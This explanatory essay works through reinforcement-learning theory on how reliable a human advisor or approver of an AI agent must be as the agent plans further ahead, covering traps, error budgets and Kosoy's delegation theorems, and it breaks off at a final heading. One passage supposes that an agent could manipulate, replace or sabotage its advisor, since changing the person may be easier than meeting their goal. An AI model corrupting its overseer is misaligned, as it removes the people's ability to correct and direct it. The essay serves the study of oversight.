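# How reliable must a human overseer be as an agent's planning horizon lengthens?

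## What do planning horizon, overseer and reliability mean?

Human oversight of an AI agent means that a person advises the agent, corrects it or approves what it does. This works only if the person is right often enough, and how often that is depends partly on how far ahead the agent plans. An agent working towards results thousands of moves away can lose all of them through a single wrong step, whereas one that considers only its next move loses little by following one piece of bad advice. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards, have asked whether the person must become more reliable as the agent plans further ahead, and by how much. In some of their theorems the required reliability rises steeply and in others it does not rise at all, largely because the theorems assume different kinds of human error.

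### How far ahead an agent plans

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the standard model, in which an agent and its environment interact in discrete steps. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. It then receives a reward (a single number), and the environment enters a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to collect as much future reward as it can.

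If the task never ends, that total can be infinite. The usual remedy is to multiply a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^(k−1), where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the agent is myopic and considers only the next reward, and it becomes farsighted as γ approaches 1. With discounting, a constant reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 10,000 for γ = 0.9999. This sum is the agent's planning horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter to it. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* interprets γ as the probability that the agent survives each step. An agent with a 99% chance of surviving each step lasts 100 steps on average.

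Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its face value. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps that contains all but a fraction ε of the total weight, which is 299 steps for ε = 5% and γ = 0.99. As γ nears 1, the two measures grow in proportion, so the choice between them changes the constants in a result but not how fast reliability has to rise.

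People also use "horizon" for the length of task an agent can complete, which is different from its planning horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures task length by how long human experts take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR says this is not how long an agent can act on its own, since agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

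How long agents run unattended is a separate measurement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. During that period, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours of human work.

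Neither figure shows what γ is, since a program could run unattended for a year and never look more than one step ahead. Task length and running time do affect how many decisions come up for checking, but they can be misleading guides to that number. For example, METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but the person who checks the answers still has a thousand decisions to make.

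### What an overseer does

"Overseer" here means any human who advises, demonstrates to, rates or approves an agent. An overseer's errors cause harm differently in each role.

An advisor acts in the agent's place. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent has one extra action at every step, which is to delegate. When it delegates, the advisor picks the real action, which affects the environment exactly as if the agent had picked it. Nobody checks the advisor's choice, so a wrong one takes effect at once.

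When the agent asks for help, a mentor shows what they would do. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a mentor and measures the agent against the mentor's own performance. Its guarantee therefore still holds when the mentor is mediocre, but the performance it guarantees is lower.

A rater scores behaviour or compares two examples of it, and a training procedure turns these ratings into a reward. A rating may have no immediate effect on the world, but a mistaken one can teach the agent a mistaken goal, and the agent then repeats the error whenever it applies what it learned.

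An approver sees a proposed action and allows or blocks it. Allowing a harmful action and blocking a harmless one are both errors, but their consequences are very different. Approval can also gradually give way to looser supervision. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Automated review has since become the default, so people now make far fewer of these decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a check that reviews each action in place of the approver, and an October update extended it to new sessions in most Claude apps on the company's Pro, Max and Team plans.

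In the simplest sense, an overseer's reliability is the chance that any given decision they make is free of error. This definition doesn't specify what counts as an error, and a single percentage doesn't distinguish a second-best choice from a ruinous one. In Kosoy's theorem, which treats the two separately, the advisor must never make a ruinous choice but needs only some small probability of making the best one.

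### Traps

The theory defines a ruinous choice using regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy. Kosoy uses the best possible policy as the reference, while Plaut and colleagues use the mentor's policy. A trap is a state from which the agent can never recover the lost value, however well it acts afterwards.

Kosoy's example of a trap has two states. The agent starts in the good one and has two actions, *a* and *b*. Each time it takes *a*, it stays there and receives a reward of 1. If it ever takes *b*, it moves to the other state and receives 0 forever, whatever it does. A second world is identical except that the effects of *a* and *b* are swapped. The agent does not know which world it is in.

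No learning algorithm does well in both worlds. Suppose the agent's first action is *a* with probability p. It loses the whole horizon's reward with probability at least 1−p in the original world and at least p in the swapped world. These probabilities sum to 1, so in one of the worlds the agent has at least an even chance of losing everything. Its expected regret in that world is at least 50 at a horizon of 100, and at least 5,000 at a horizon of 10,000. A cleverer or more patient agent would do no better, because it can observe no difference between the worlds before it acts. Its first action reveals which world it is in, but in one of them it has already lost the reward by then.

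Plaut and colleagues call their version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, and they list the assumptions that most of learning theory uses to avoid it. Some papers assume that every error can be corrected later, and some that the agent is returned to its starting state at regular intervals. Others measure only how well the agent does from whatever state it has reached, so an agent already in Hell counts as a success because all its remaining actions are equally bad. These assumptions are little help outside a laboratory. A self-driving car, they note, cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. Kosoy adds that algorithms with good guarantees under such assumptions explore at random, and so eventually enter every trap they encounter.

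So the agent needs knowledge from outside. Its designer could write that knowledge down as a formal specification, but Kosoy puts a human in the loop because much of what people know about danger is intuitive and hard to formalise. An earlier essay of hers, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, states that prior knowledge about the world limits the value that anyone can guarantee to obtain.

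Now suppose an overseer names the safe action and is right 99% of the time in either world. An agent that obeys loses everything with probability 1%. Its expected loss is 1 unit of reward at a horizon of 100 and 100 units at a horizon of 10,000, but both are 1% of the reward available. Kosoy's theorem measures loss as a share of the available reward, so by that measure a single fatal decision doesn't require a more reliable overseer when the horizon is longer. A longer horizon becomes a problem when there are many such decisions.

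### The arithmetic of repeated decisions

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs across all steps, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

If an overseer's errors are independent, the chance of making none is the product of the chances of getting each decision right, so it shrinks quickly as decisions accumulate. An overseer who is right 99.9% of the time, and whose errors are independent and irreversible, has a 90.5% chance of making 100 decisions without an error, a 36.8% chance of making 1,000 and a 0.0045% chance of making 10,000.

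An error budget is the total chance of an irreversible mistake that one is willing to tolerate over the whole horizon. Dividing it by the number of decisions gives the approximate error rate allowed per decision. A budget of 5% over 10,000 decisions allows about 5 errors per million decisions, and the same budget over 100,000 decisions allows a tenth of that rate.

The table shows these figures alongside the reward the agent can expect to keep. The assumptions are one overseer decision per step, a planning horizon equal to the number of decisions, and a reward of 1 per step until something goes wrong.

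| Decisions, and planning horizon | Chance of no error at 99.9% | Value kept if any error is fatal | Value kept if each error costs 10 units | Errors per million that a 5% budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 91% | 99% | 513 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 50% | 99% | 51 |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 9% | 99% | 5 |

If a single error ends all further reward, an agent with an error rate of p per step and a horizon of H earns a share 1/(1 + p(H−1)) of the value it would earn without errors. This share falls more slowly than the chance of finishing without an error, because the agent collects reward until the error occurs. The agent loses half the value when the horizon reaches about 1/p, which is 1,000 steps for the 99.9% overseer. To keep the share constant as H grows, p has to fall in proportion.

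An error rate of 5 per million is also very hard to confirm. Someone would have to see about 600,000 decisions in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that the true rate was that low. METR (2026) estimates that measuring AI agents at 99% reliability, a far looser standard, would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths.

In the fourth column, by contrast, the average loss per step is the same at every horizon. If each error causes a fixed loss of 10 units and the agent then carries on as before, an error rate of one in a thousand causes an average loss of 0.01 units per step. The total loss grows with the length of the run, but so does the total reward. Kosoy's bound similarly implies that the loss from a single nonfatal error, as a share of all the value available, shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1.

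A longer horizon can even make an error less serious. Suppose a mistake stops all reward for 1,000 steps, and then everything returns to normal. An agent with a horizon of 100 steps loses almost all the reward it is optimizing for, while one with a horizon of 10,000 loses under 10%.

Because errors can be lasting rather than passing, ordinary learning guarantees provide little assurance of safety. Under these guarantees, the average regret per step goes to zero, but an agent can still make any number of serious mistakes if they become rare enough. Plaut and colleagues require the total probability of catastrophe to go to zero, which is a much stronger condition.

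### Which decisions, how many, and whether errors are independent

How reliable the overseer must be depends on whether errors are irreversible, how many decisions reach the overseer, and whether the errors are independent of one another. The planning horizon affects the required reliability through these three factors.

Irreversible actions seem to be a small minority in current use. In a sample of nearly a million actions taken through its public programming interface, Anthropic judged 0.8% to be irreversible. If that rate held over a run of 10,000 actions, about 80 would be irreversible, and the 99.9% overseer would make no errors on those 80 with probability 92%. The 0.8% figure could understate the risk, because Claude classified the actions one at a time, so a series of individually harmless steps that together did lasting damage would not show up. It could also overstate the risk,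 because Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which nobody can unsend but which is seldom a trap in Kosoy's sense.

The number of decisions need not grow as fast as the horizon either. An agent that learns from each answer can ask less and less often, and if the number of fatal decisions put to the overseer stopped growing, the reliability required of the overseer would stop rising too.

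Using the same 99.9% for every step assumes that errors are independent, which is hard to justify. Multiplying the step-by-step chances does not itself require independence, as Plaut and colleagues point out, because each chance is conditional on no earlier catastrophe. Suppose, for example, that 999 overseers in 1,000 never err and the remaining one has misunderstood the task and errs every time. Average reliability is still 99.9%, but a randomly chosen overseer has a 99.9% chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without an error.

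Errors can also be concentrated in hard decisions, so an overseer's overall record can overstate their reliability when the agent chooses what to hand over. Suppose an overseer is right 99.99% of the time on routine decisions and 90% of the time on hard ones, and one decision in a hundred is hard. Their overall record is again about 99.9%. Over 10,000 decisions, an agent that delegates only the hard ones leaves the overseer with 100. The overseer's chance of getting all 100 right is 0.0027%, whereas the overall rate of 99.9% would imply a chance of about nine in ten.

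## How rational must an advisor be when only the advisor knows the goal?

A single error rate treats all mistakes alike, yet a person may take more care when more is at stake. Kosoy's essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* models the advisor as someone who makes small mistakes often and large ones rarely. The rationality parameter β sets how quickly mistakes become rarer as they become more serious. Kosoy proves that at long horizons the agent gets nearly all the value it could have got, provided that β grows faster than the horizon to the power 2/3. Under this condition, the advisor has to become more careful about lasting losses as the horizon lengthens, but may become worse at everyday choices.

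### What the agent and the advisor know

The agent does not know how its environment works, and because it never sees a reward, it does not know the goal either. The advisor knows both. When the agent delegates, it sees which action the advisor takes, and it has to infer the goal from those actions. Inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns behaviour from rewards.

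The agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each describing an environment, a reward function and how the advisor would behave there. The list may be infinite, but it must include the true hypothesis.

Kosoy gives a reward n steps from now a weight of e^(−n/t) and divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, so does the value of any plan. The discount factor is e^(−1/t) per step, and the weights add up to about t, so t is the planning horizon. An agent that could have earned 1 at every step loses a value of 1 if it enters a trap at the start, whatever the horizon, but only about 1/t if it misses the reward of one step.

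### The condition on the advisor

Write V for the value of the best available action, and Q for the value of some action *a* if everything after it goes as well as possible. The cost of choosing *a* is then V − Q. An advisor is strictly β-rational if, in every situation and for every action,

P(*a*) ≤ exp[β(Q − V)] × P(the advisor's likeliest action).

At β = 100, an action that loses 1% of the total value can be at most 37% as likely as the advisor's favourite action, and one that loses 10% can be at most 0.005% as likely. An advisor who errs less also qualifies. The favourite must be optimal, since otherwise the formula would require it to be less likely than itself. Kosoy (2017) called this a "rather strong assumption" in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* and dropped it for agents that can see their own reward.

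According to the theorem, if β(t)/t^(2/3) grows without limit as t does, some policy makes the gap between the agent's expected value and the best possible value shrink to zero in every world on its list. Any agent that maximises expected value achieves this, as long as it initially gives each hypothesis some positive probability.

### Where the 2/3 comes from

A reader's comment on the essay briefly explains the exponent, and the proof supplies the details. Suppose there are N hypotheses. At each step, the agent uses its current beliefs to calculate the expected loss from each action. If the smallest expected loss is below a threshold of 1/(β × t^c), where c is an exponent still to be chosen, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it delegates. A more rational advisor has a higher β, which lowers the threshold and makes the agent delegate more readily.

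The agent acts alone on most steps and loses less than the threshold each time. The discounted number of steps is about t, so the agent's total loss from acting alone is at most about t^(1−c)/β.

The number of delegations is limited because the agent learns something from each one. It delegates only when every action has a high expected loss across its hypotheses, which means that different actions are good under different hypotheses. The hypotheses must then also predict different behavior from the advisor. If every action has an expected loss of at least x, the predicted probabilities differ by order βx, and the advisor's choice provides information of at least order (βx)². At the threshold for delegating, this is t^(−2c). The agent starts with ln N units of uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, so it can delegate only about t^(2c) × ln N times before no uncertainty remains.

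Each delegation also adds to the expected loss, because the advisor can make mistakes. A mistake that causes a loss of x has a relative probability of at most e^(−βx), so it contributes at most x × e^(−βx) to the expected loss. That product is largest at x = 1/β, so the expected loss per delegation is at most of order 1/β. The expected loss from all the delegations together is about t^(2c)/β.

Raising c reduces the loss from acting alone, which is of order t^(1−c)/β, but increases the loss from delegating, which is of order t^(2c)/β. The larger loss determines the order of the total, so the best c makes the two exponents equal. Setting 1 − c = 2c gives c = 1/3, and both losses are then of order t^(2/3)/β. They go to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

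The agent in the proof discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below t^(−1/3), which keeps the information argument valid. Occasionally it discards the true hypothesis, which adds a further loss of at most about N/t^(1/3). This loss shrinks as t grows, whatever the advisor does.

The agent delegates on about t^(2/3) of the first t steps, so the share of steps it delegates falls towards zero as t grows. Kosoy notes that the theorem still holds if each delegation carries an extra penalty, for example for the advisor's time. If the penalty equals one step's reward, the penalties total about t^(−1/3) of the available value.

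### Traps, wasted steps and setbacks in between

In the comments, Kosoy illustrates the condition with three actions. One leads to a trap with zero reward forever. The other two change nothing, but the idle action earns 0 on this step and the good action earns 1.

If β is exactly at the boundary, t^(2/3), it equals 100 at a horizon of 1,000. The trap loses nearly all the value, so the advisor may choose it with a relative probability of about e^(−100), or 4 in 10^44. Idling loses only a thousandth of the value, so the advisor needs to prefer the good action to the idle one by only about 1.11 to 1. At a horizon of 1,000,000, β is 10,000. The trap's relative probability falls to about e^(−10,000), and the required preference for the good action over idling falls to about 1.01 to 1.

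The table adds two mistakes of intermediate size. Each entry is the highest probability the condition allows for that mistake, relative to the probability of the advisor's most likely action.

| Mistake | Horizon 1,000 (β = 100) | Horizon 1,000,000 (β = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Waste one step | 90% | 99% |
| Waste 100 steps | 0.007% | 37% |
| Lose a tenth of all value for good | 0.005% | e^(−1,000) |
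| Lose everything (the trap) | e^(−100) | e^(−10,000) |

At the shorter horizon, wasting 100 steps is about as bad as permanently losing a tenth of the total value, so the advisor must avoid both with similar care. At the longer horizon, the agent has time to make up for 100 wasted steps, so the advisor may waste them often, but it must almost never cause the permanent loss.

An advisor this indifferent to idling would collect only about half the value if they acted alone. At the boundary, they would pick the good action about 52% of the time at a horizon of 1,000 and barely more than 50% at 1,000,000. The agent does better because it learns from the advisor's choices. Suppose the agent doesn't know which of the three actions is which, so there are six possible worlds. It can delegate for a while, see which action the advisor picks most often, and take that action from then on.

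The same example shows why β has to grow faster than t^(2/3) for a learner that delegates t^(2/3) times. If β grew only in proportion to t^(2/3), an agent with a horizon of 1,000 would delegate 100 times, and there would be about a 69% chance that the advisor chose the good action more often than the idle one. At a horizon of 1,000,000, the agent would delegate 10,000 times, but the chance would still be about 69% because the advisor's preference for the good action would be much weaker.

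The trap probabilities are astronomically small because a single parameter, β, governs every kind of mistake in the model, and it must be large to limit smaller mistakes. Avoiding traps alone would hardly require β to rise. A β of about 17 keeps the trap probability to 5 in 100 million per decision, or 5% over a million delegated decisions, whereas the boundary value at a horizon of 1,000,000 is 10,000. In the proof, the mistakes that lose the most reward, weighted by how often they occur, are those that each lose 1/β of the total. At the boundary, this is ten steps' reward at a horizon of 1,000 and a hundred steps' reward at a horizon of 1,000,000. The agent can recover from each of these mistakes, but an advisor of this kind makes them often.

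The agent is far less careful than its advisor. At the boundary its threshold is exactly 1/t, so it acts alone whenever it expects to lose less than one step's reward. At a horizon of 1,000, it would accept nearly a 1-in-1,000 chance of a trap on a single step. One reader asked whether the agent should consult the advisor every time, since disaster is always possible. Kosoy replied that no loss is infinite in this framework, so the agent can take such risks as long as their total probability goes to zero as t grows.

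### The units of β

β can rise with the horizon without any change in the advisor, because β multiplies a share of the total value and one step is a smaller share of a longer future. Kosoy's essay gives the example of an environment where the reward depends only on the latest action and observation. Suppose the advisor chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(b × next reward), where b is a constant. A difference of 1 in the next reward is worth about 1/t of the total, so this advisor's β is about b × t. At long horizons, that is well above what the theorem requires, even though the advisor's noise per unit of reward stays the same. With β proportional to t, the agent loses about t^(2/3) steps' worth of reward in all, which matches the regret bound Kosoy later quoted for the result.

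The condition seems mild in this special case, where nothing has lasting effects. When actions do have lasting effects, the advisor has to judge the value of whole futures, so it matters how the advisor's errors grow as those futures get longer.

Two advisors who both have β = 100 at a horizon of 1,000 behave identically there but can differ at longer horizons. The first advisor's noise is constant in units of total reward, so a difference of ten steps' reward produces the same odds at any horizon. The second's is constant as a percentage of the total, so a difference of 1% produces the same odds at any horizon. At a horizon of 1,000,000, the first has β = 100,000, ten times the boundary value of 10,000, while the second still has β = 100, a hundredth of it. To reach the boundary, the second would have to notice differences of 0.01% as well as they now notice differences of 1%. The theorem's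 practical meaning depends on which advisor real people resemble, which is an empirical question.

Recent work on inferring goals from noisy choices mostly assumes the first kind of person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a program that watches a person who is still learning what they want. The person's choices follow a noisy-rational model with a fixed β, applied to undiscounted total reward, and the person's estimates of value gradually converge to the truth. For this case, the paper proves guarantees for a simple method that picks the reward function whose predicted choices match the observed frequencies. It conjectures, but does not prove, a bound of order β√T on the reward lost over T steps by acting on the inferred goal. The program only watches, so the work does not cover delegation or traps.

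Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that watching a person who learns to act almost perfectly can reveal which action is best but not how much worse the others are. Information about how much worse they are comes from the noise in a person's choices.

### Does β have to grow this fast?

The theorem gives a sufficient condition, but Kosoy's essay does not prove that an agent with a less rational advisor must fail. The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing upper bounds in one algorithm, so a better algorithm or a tighter proof might lower it.

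However, it cannot fall below 1/2, as a version of the example without the trap shows. The agent has two actions, one good and one idle, and does not know which is which. The advisor prefers the good one at odds of about 1 + β/t to 1. Detecting such a slight preference, like detecting a slight bias in a coin, takes on the order of (t/β)² observations, but the agent has only about t steps before most of the value is gone. Unless β grows faster than √t, the agent cannot learn in time which action is good, however it behaves, so it loses a substantial share of the value in one of the two possible worlds. With β = 100 and a horizon of 1,000,000, for example, it would need about a hundred million delegations.

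The slowest growth in β that works for every such advisor therefore lies between t^(1/2) and t^(2/3). At a horizon of 1,000,000, these are 1,000 and 10,000. The argument for the lower bound involves no irreversible mistakes. β has to grow because the agent must infer the goal from someone's choices, and on this scale each choice matters less as the horizon lengthens.

The guarantee is also weak at any horizon that people would normally consider. With three actions and six hypotheses, the proof bounds the agent's loss, averaged over the six worlds, by about 357 × t^(2/3)/β + 5/t^(1/3). If the advisor has β = t, which means quite ordinary noise on the next reward, the bound is below 100% only for horizons above about 48 million steps and below 10% only above about 48 billion. The agent could do far better in practice, because such an advisor prefers the good action to the idle one by 2.7 to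 1, which an agent could spot within a few dozen delegations. The theorem supports a claim about how reliability should scale with the horizon, but it doesn't establish what β a particular system requires.

### Can one advisor serve every horizon?

A reader of the essay raised an objection that seems to refute the theorem. The agent avoids traps mainly by delegating to a noisy advisor. Such an advisor has some positive probability of taking any action whose badness is limited, including one that leads into a trap. The agent then enters a trap with some probability p above zero, so its regret must grow in proportion to the horizon.

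Kosoy accepted that regret is at least of order pt for a fixed policy. The theorem, however, uses a different agent and advisor for each value of t, and p(t) falls towards zero as t grows, so p(t) × t grows more slowly than t. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines regret for a single policy over ever longer periods, and that regret can grow more slowly than time only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

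The reply preserves the theorem, but only by comparing different advisors at different horizons. A designer who lengthens an agent's horizon usually keeps the same advisors, and if their β does not rise with t, the guarantee no longer holds. Linear regret need not be disastrous in itself, since a fixed chance of a trap removes the same share of the value at any horizon. A constant β causes a worse problem, because the advisor's preferences among everyday actions become too weak for the agent to learn from as the horizon grows.

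The agent needs tuning as well, since both its threshold and the level at which it discards hypotheses depend on t. If a designer sets the threshold for a horizon of 1,000, at a thousandth of the total value per step, but runs the agent with a horizon of 1,000,000, the permitted losses add up to a thousand times the total value, and the bound no longer rules anything out. Kosoy's 2019 algorithm, in which the agent sees its own reward, has the same limitation because its parameters have to match the intended discount.

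### Advisors who can be corrupted

The discussion so far assumes that the advisor's reliability doesn't change. Kosoy's essay also allows for events after which the advisor's choices mean nothing. Someone might sabotage the channel between the advisor and the agent, or manipulate or replace the advisor. The agent might do this too, since an agent that learns its goal from a person could find it easier to change the person than to achieve the person's current goal.

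The theorem still holds under two conditions. First, it must be possible to avoid corruption for much longer than the horizon while keeping most of the value. Second, until corruption happens, the advisor must choose as though the agent would behave in the worst possible way afterwards. Such an advisor avoids corruption about as firmly as they would avoid a trap, and the agent learns from their choices to do the same.

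Kosoy thought this much too strong. By the time corruption occurs, the agent may already know enough to detect it and continue without the advisor, and even an agent relying on its initial beliefs would usually do better than the worst possible policy. Her follow-up post, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, relaxes the definition. Each action is assigned the loss that would make the advisor's choices β-rational, which is infinite for an action the advisor never takes. Along any course of events, the sum of these implied losses must be at least the sum of the true losses, apart from a difference that vanishes as t grows. An advisor may therefore underrate some dangers if they overrated the danger of the steps that led there. β must still grow faster than t^(2/3).

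The simplest example is a set of corrupt states that the agent can reach only through an action the advisor would never take. Inside those states, the advisor can behave arbitrarily. The new definition also covers partial corruption, in which the advisor still gives advice but underestimates how bad every action is by up to some amount δ. To compensate, the advisor must have overestimated how bad it would be to become corrupted. If corruption could begin almost immediately, the overestimate must be about δ × t, where t is the planning horizon. If δ is a thousandth of the total value, the overestimate must equal the total value at a horizon of 1,000 and a thousand times the total value at a horizon of 1,000,000. A small but lasting bias therefore requires more caution beforehand as the horizon grows, because the agent would follow the biased advice for longer.

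### Advisors who have only beliefs

The theorem assumes that the advisor in some sense knows the true environment, which Kosoy called unrealistic. But she argued that no proof could drop this assumption entirely, because of cases like the pair of worlds in which the safe action and the trap are swapped.

Kosoy instead offers a corollary for advisors who have beliefs about the environment rather than knowledge of it. Their choices must be β-rational given those beliefs, with the same growth in β. The agent must also regard the beliefs as calibrated, so that if it learned that the advisor gives some world a 30% chance, it would give that world a 30% chance too. As t grows, the agent then does as well as the best possible policy, judged by the advisor's beliefs. Kosoy considers this arguably the best that anyone could expect, since a designer who uses the agent gets the best available result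 according to their own understanding of the world.

The agent also approaches the best result in the actual world only if it could learn to act well in all the worlds the advisor thinks possible. Traps, meaning mistakes that can't be reversed, are the obvious obstacle. Suppose the advisor is 99.9% sure that an action is safe and very profitable, but it is a trap. β measures how closely a person's choices follow their beliefs, so an advisor with an enormous β would choose the action almost every time, and the agent would learn to do the same. So no value of β, at any horizon, protects the agent from a trap that the advisor believes is the right choice.

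## How weak can the advisor be when the agent sees its own reward?

The advisor in the t^(2/3) theorem must become more rational as the horizon lengthens because the agent learns its goal from the advisor's choices. An agent that sees its own reward can find out which results are good, so it needs an advisor mainly to learn which actions are safe to try. Kosoy proves that in this case the advisor can be very poor at everyday decisions, and can even get worse at them as the horizon lengthens. But the theorem still requires that the advisor never enter a trap.

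### What makes an advisor sane

The environment has finitely many states and actions, and each state has a fixed reward between 0 and 1. As before, the agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, but the list is now finite, with N entries. Each state has the same reward under every hypothesis, so the agent knows all the rewards from the start.

An advisor is ε-sane if they never take an action that reduces the value obtainable in the long run, and if in every state they take an optimal action with probability above ε. Kosoy takes the limit of each action's value as γ approaches 1 to separate permanent losses from temporary ones. Wasting a thousand steps does not lower this limit, but a permanent 1% cut in reward does, so it counts as a trap.

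If no action does lasting damage, an advisor who picks uniformly at random among ten actions is sane for any ε below 1/10. This advisor generally loses a fixed share of the value at every horizon, as would an agent that always delegated to it. The agent therefore has to do much better than its advisor.

### How the agent decides when to delegate

Kosoy's algorithm adds a safety check to a standard method called posterior sampling.

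1. At the start of each interval of L steps, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities.
2. At each step, it finds the best action under the drawn hypothesis and checks that action against every hypothesis still on the list. If the advisor would never take the action under one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
3. It observes the new state, along with the advisor's action if it delegated, and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.
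4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis partway through an interval, it takes any action that passes the check for the rest of that interval, and delegates when no action passes.

When two possible worlds differ only in which action is safe and which is a trap, no agent can solve the problem alone, but one delegation is enough. Suppose *a* is safe, but the agent draws the hypothesis that *b* is. The agent delegates instead of taking *b*, because a sane advisor would never take *b* if *a* were safe. The advisor then takes *a*. No sane advisor would do so if *a* were the trap, so the probability of the drawn hypothesis falls to zero and the agent takes *a* from then on.

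Without the discarding step, a hypothesis with a one-in-a-million probability could keep the agent delegating. But discarding hypotheses means taking calculated risks, including a chance of up to η(N−1) of discarding the true one, after which the agent could enter a trap even though its advisor is perfectly sane. Kosoy lowers η as the horizon lengthens, so an agent that plans further ahead is more cautious.

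### How much it loses and how often it asks

The agent loses value in four ways. Here t is again the planning horizon, and the estimates ignore constants.

The agent loses up to a share η of the total value by discarding the true hypothesis. It loses a share of about 1/L because changing hypotheses between intervals can leave it in a slightly worse position, from which it can recover. It loses about √(L/(tη)) by following wrong hypotheses while it learns from the results, and about L/(tη²ε) by delegating, since a weak advisor's choice can spoil the rest of an interval.

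Longer intervals reduce the loss from changing hypotheses, and a lower η makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis, but both increase the losses from learning and delegating. If η is t^(−1/4) and L is t^(1/4), all four losses are of order t^(−1/4). The share of value lost therefore shrinks as the horizon grows, although the total loss grows as t^(3/4).

As in the t^(2/3) proof, the agent starts with ln N units of uncertainty, and each delegation removes some of it. When the agent delegates because of a hypothesis it has drawn, that hypothesis has a probability of at least η, and under it the advisor takes the action in question with a probability above ε. Some other hypothesis, also with a probability of at least η, rules the action out. The advisor's choice therefore provides information of at least order ηε, so the agent delegates about ln N/(ηε) times. With η at t^(−1/4),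 this grows as t^(1/4). At a horizon of 1,000,000, t^(1/4) is about 32, while t^(2/3), the rate for an agent that cannot see its reward, is 10,000.

Kosoy's full bound on the share of value lost is

C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (m + 1) / t]^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions, m is roughly the number of steps' reward that a nonfatal error can cost, and C is a constant that the paper leaves unspecified. The bound applies only beyond a minimum horizon, which depends on the hypotheses and on ε.

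The number of hypotheses affects the bound most: going from 10 to 20 triples it. Even if C were 1, an agent with 10 hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and m = 1 would need a horizon of about 55 million steps before the bound fell below 100%. Kosoy expects other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the number of states and actions.

Some of this dependence on N is hard to avoid. Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) concerns a program that learns to imitate a person. A commenter on it described a case with N hypotheses and N decisions. At one decision, which the program can't identify in advance, all the false hypotheses imply that the same catastrophic action is right. At each of the others, all but one of the false hypotheses agree with the truth, and the remaining one implies that the right action is catastrophic. The program has to ask about every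 decision, so it needs N answers, where ln N might have seemed enough. Cohen agreed with the conclusion but thought the case unrealistic, because ordinary observations would rule out most false hypotheses early on.

Kosoy's agent is open to the same problem, because one dissenting hypothesis is enough to make it delegate.

### How incompetent the advisor may become

The bound depends on ε only through the term 1/(εt), so the loss still goes to zero as the horizon t grows if ε shrinks more slowly than 1/t. If ε were 1/√t, for example, the advisor would need to find the best action just over once in 1,000 tries at a horizon of 1 million, and just over once in 10,000 tries at a horizon of 100 million.

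An advisor this poor is still useful because the agent learns which action is best from the rewards. It needs the advisor only for evidence that the best action is safe, and one example can provide that. ε measures how long the agent may have to wait for the example.

When the advisor is weak, the agent compensates mainly by delegating more often. When ε is small, dividing it by ten multiplies the bound on the loss by 1.8 and the bound on the number of delegations by 5.6. If ε fell as fast as 1/t, the agent could delegate at nearly every step without exceeding the delegation bound.

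### Why one chance in a billion is too much

The safety check asks only whether the advisor's probability of taking an action is zero. Any other probability passes, however small.

In the two-world example, suppose the advisor takes the trap by accident once in a billion decisions, and the agent's hypotheses include this error rate. Half the time, the agent draws the false hypothesis, under which entering the trap is the best action. It checks that action against the true hypothesis and finds that the advisor would take it with a probability of one in a billion. Because this probability isn't zero, the agent enters the trap without asking and destroys everything.

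Leaving the error rate out of the hypotheses doesn't help. Suppose an action leads to a trap half the time, and the advisor takes it once by mistake without falling into the trap. Under the true hypothesis, the advisor would never have taken that action, so the agent assigns that hypothesis probability zero. Every remaining hypothesis allows the action, so the agent may now take it whenever it looks likely to increase reward.

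Cohen asked Kosoy about the one-in-a-billion case, and she confirmed that the theorem gives no limit on the agent's risk. She said the result would be easy to generalise to an advisor who takes unsafe actions with probability δ, provided δ is far smaller than ε, but she had worked out the details only for δ = 0.

The natural change is to replace the check for zero with a threshold between δ and ε. In the two-world example, the agent would then delegate, almost certainly see the advisor take the safe action, and discard the false hypothesis. δ must be far below ε, which limits how incompetent the advisor can be. If the advisor finds the best action no more often than they fall into traps, the agent can't tell the best action from a trap.

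### A rough allowance for lapses

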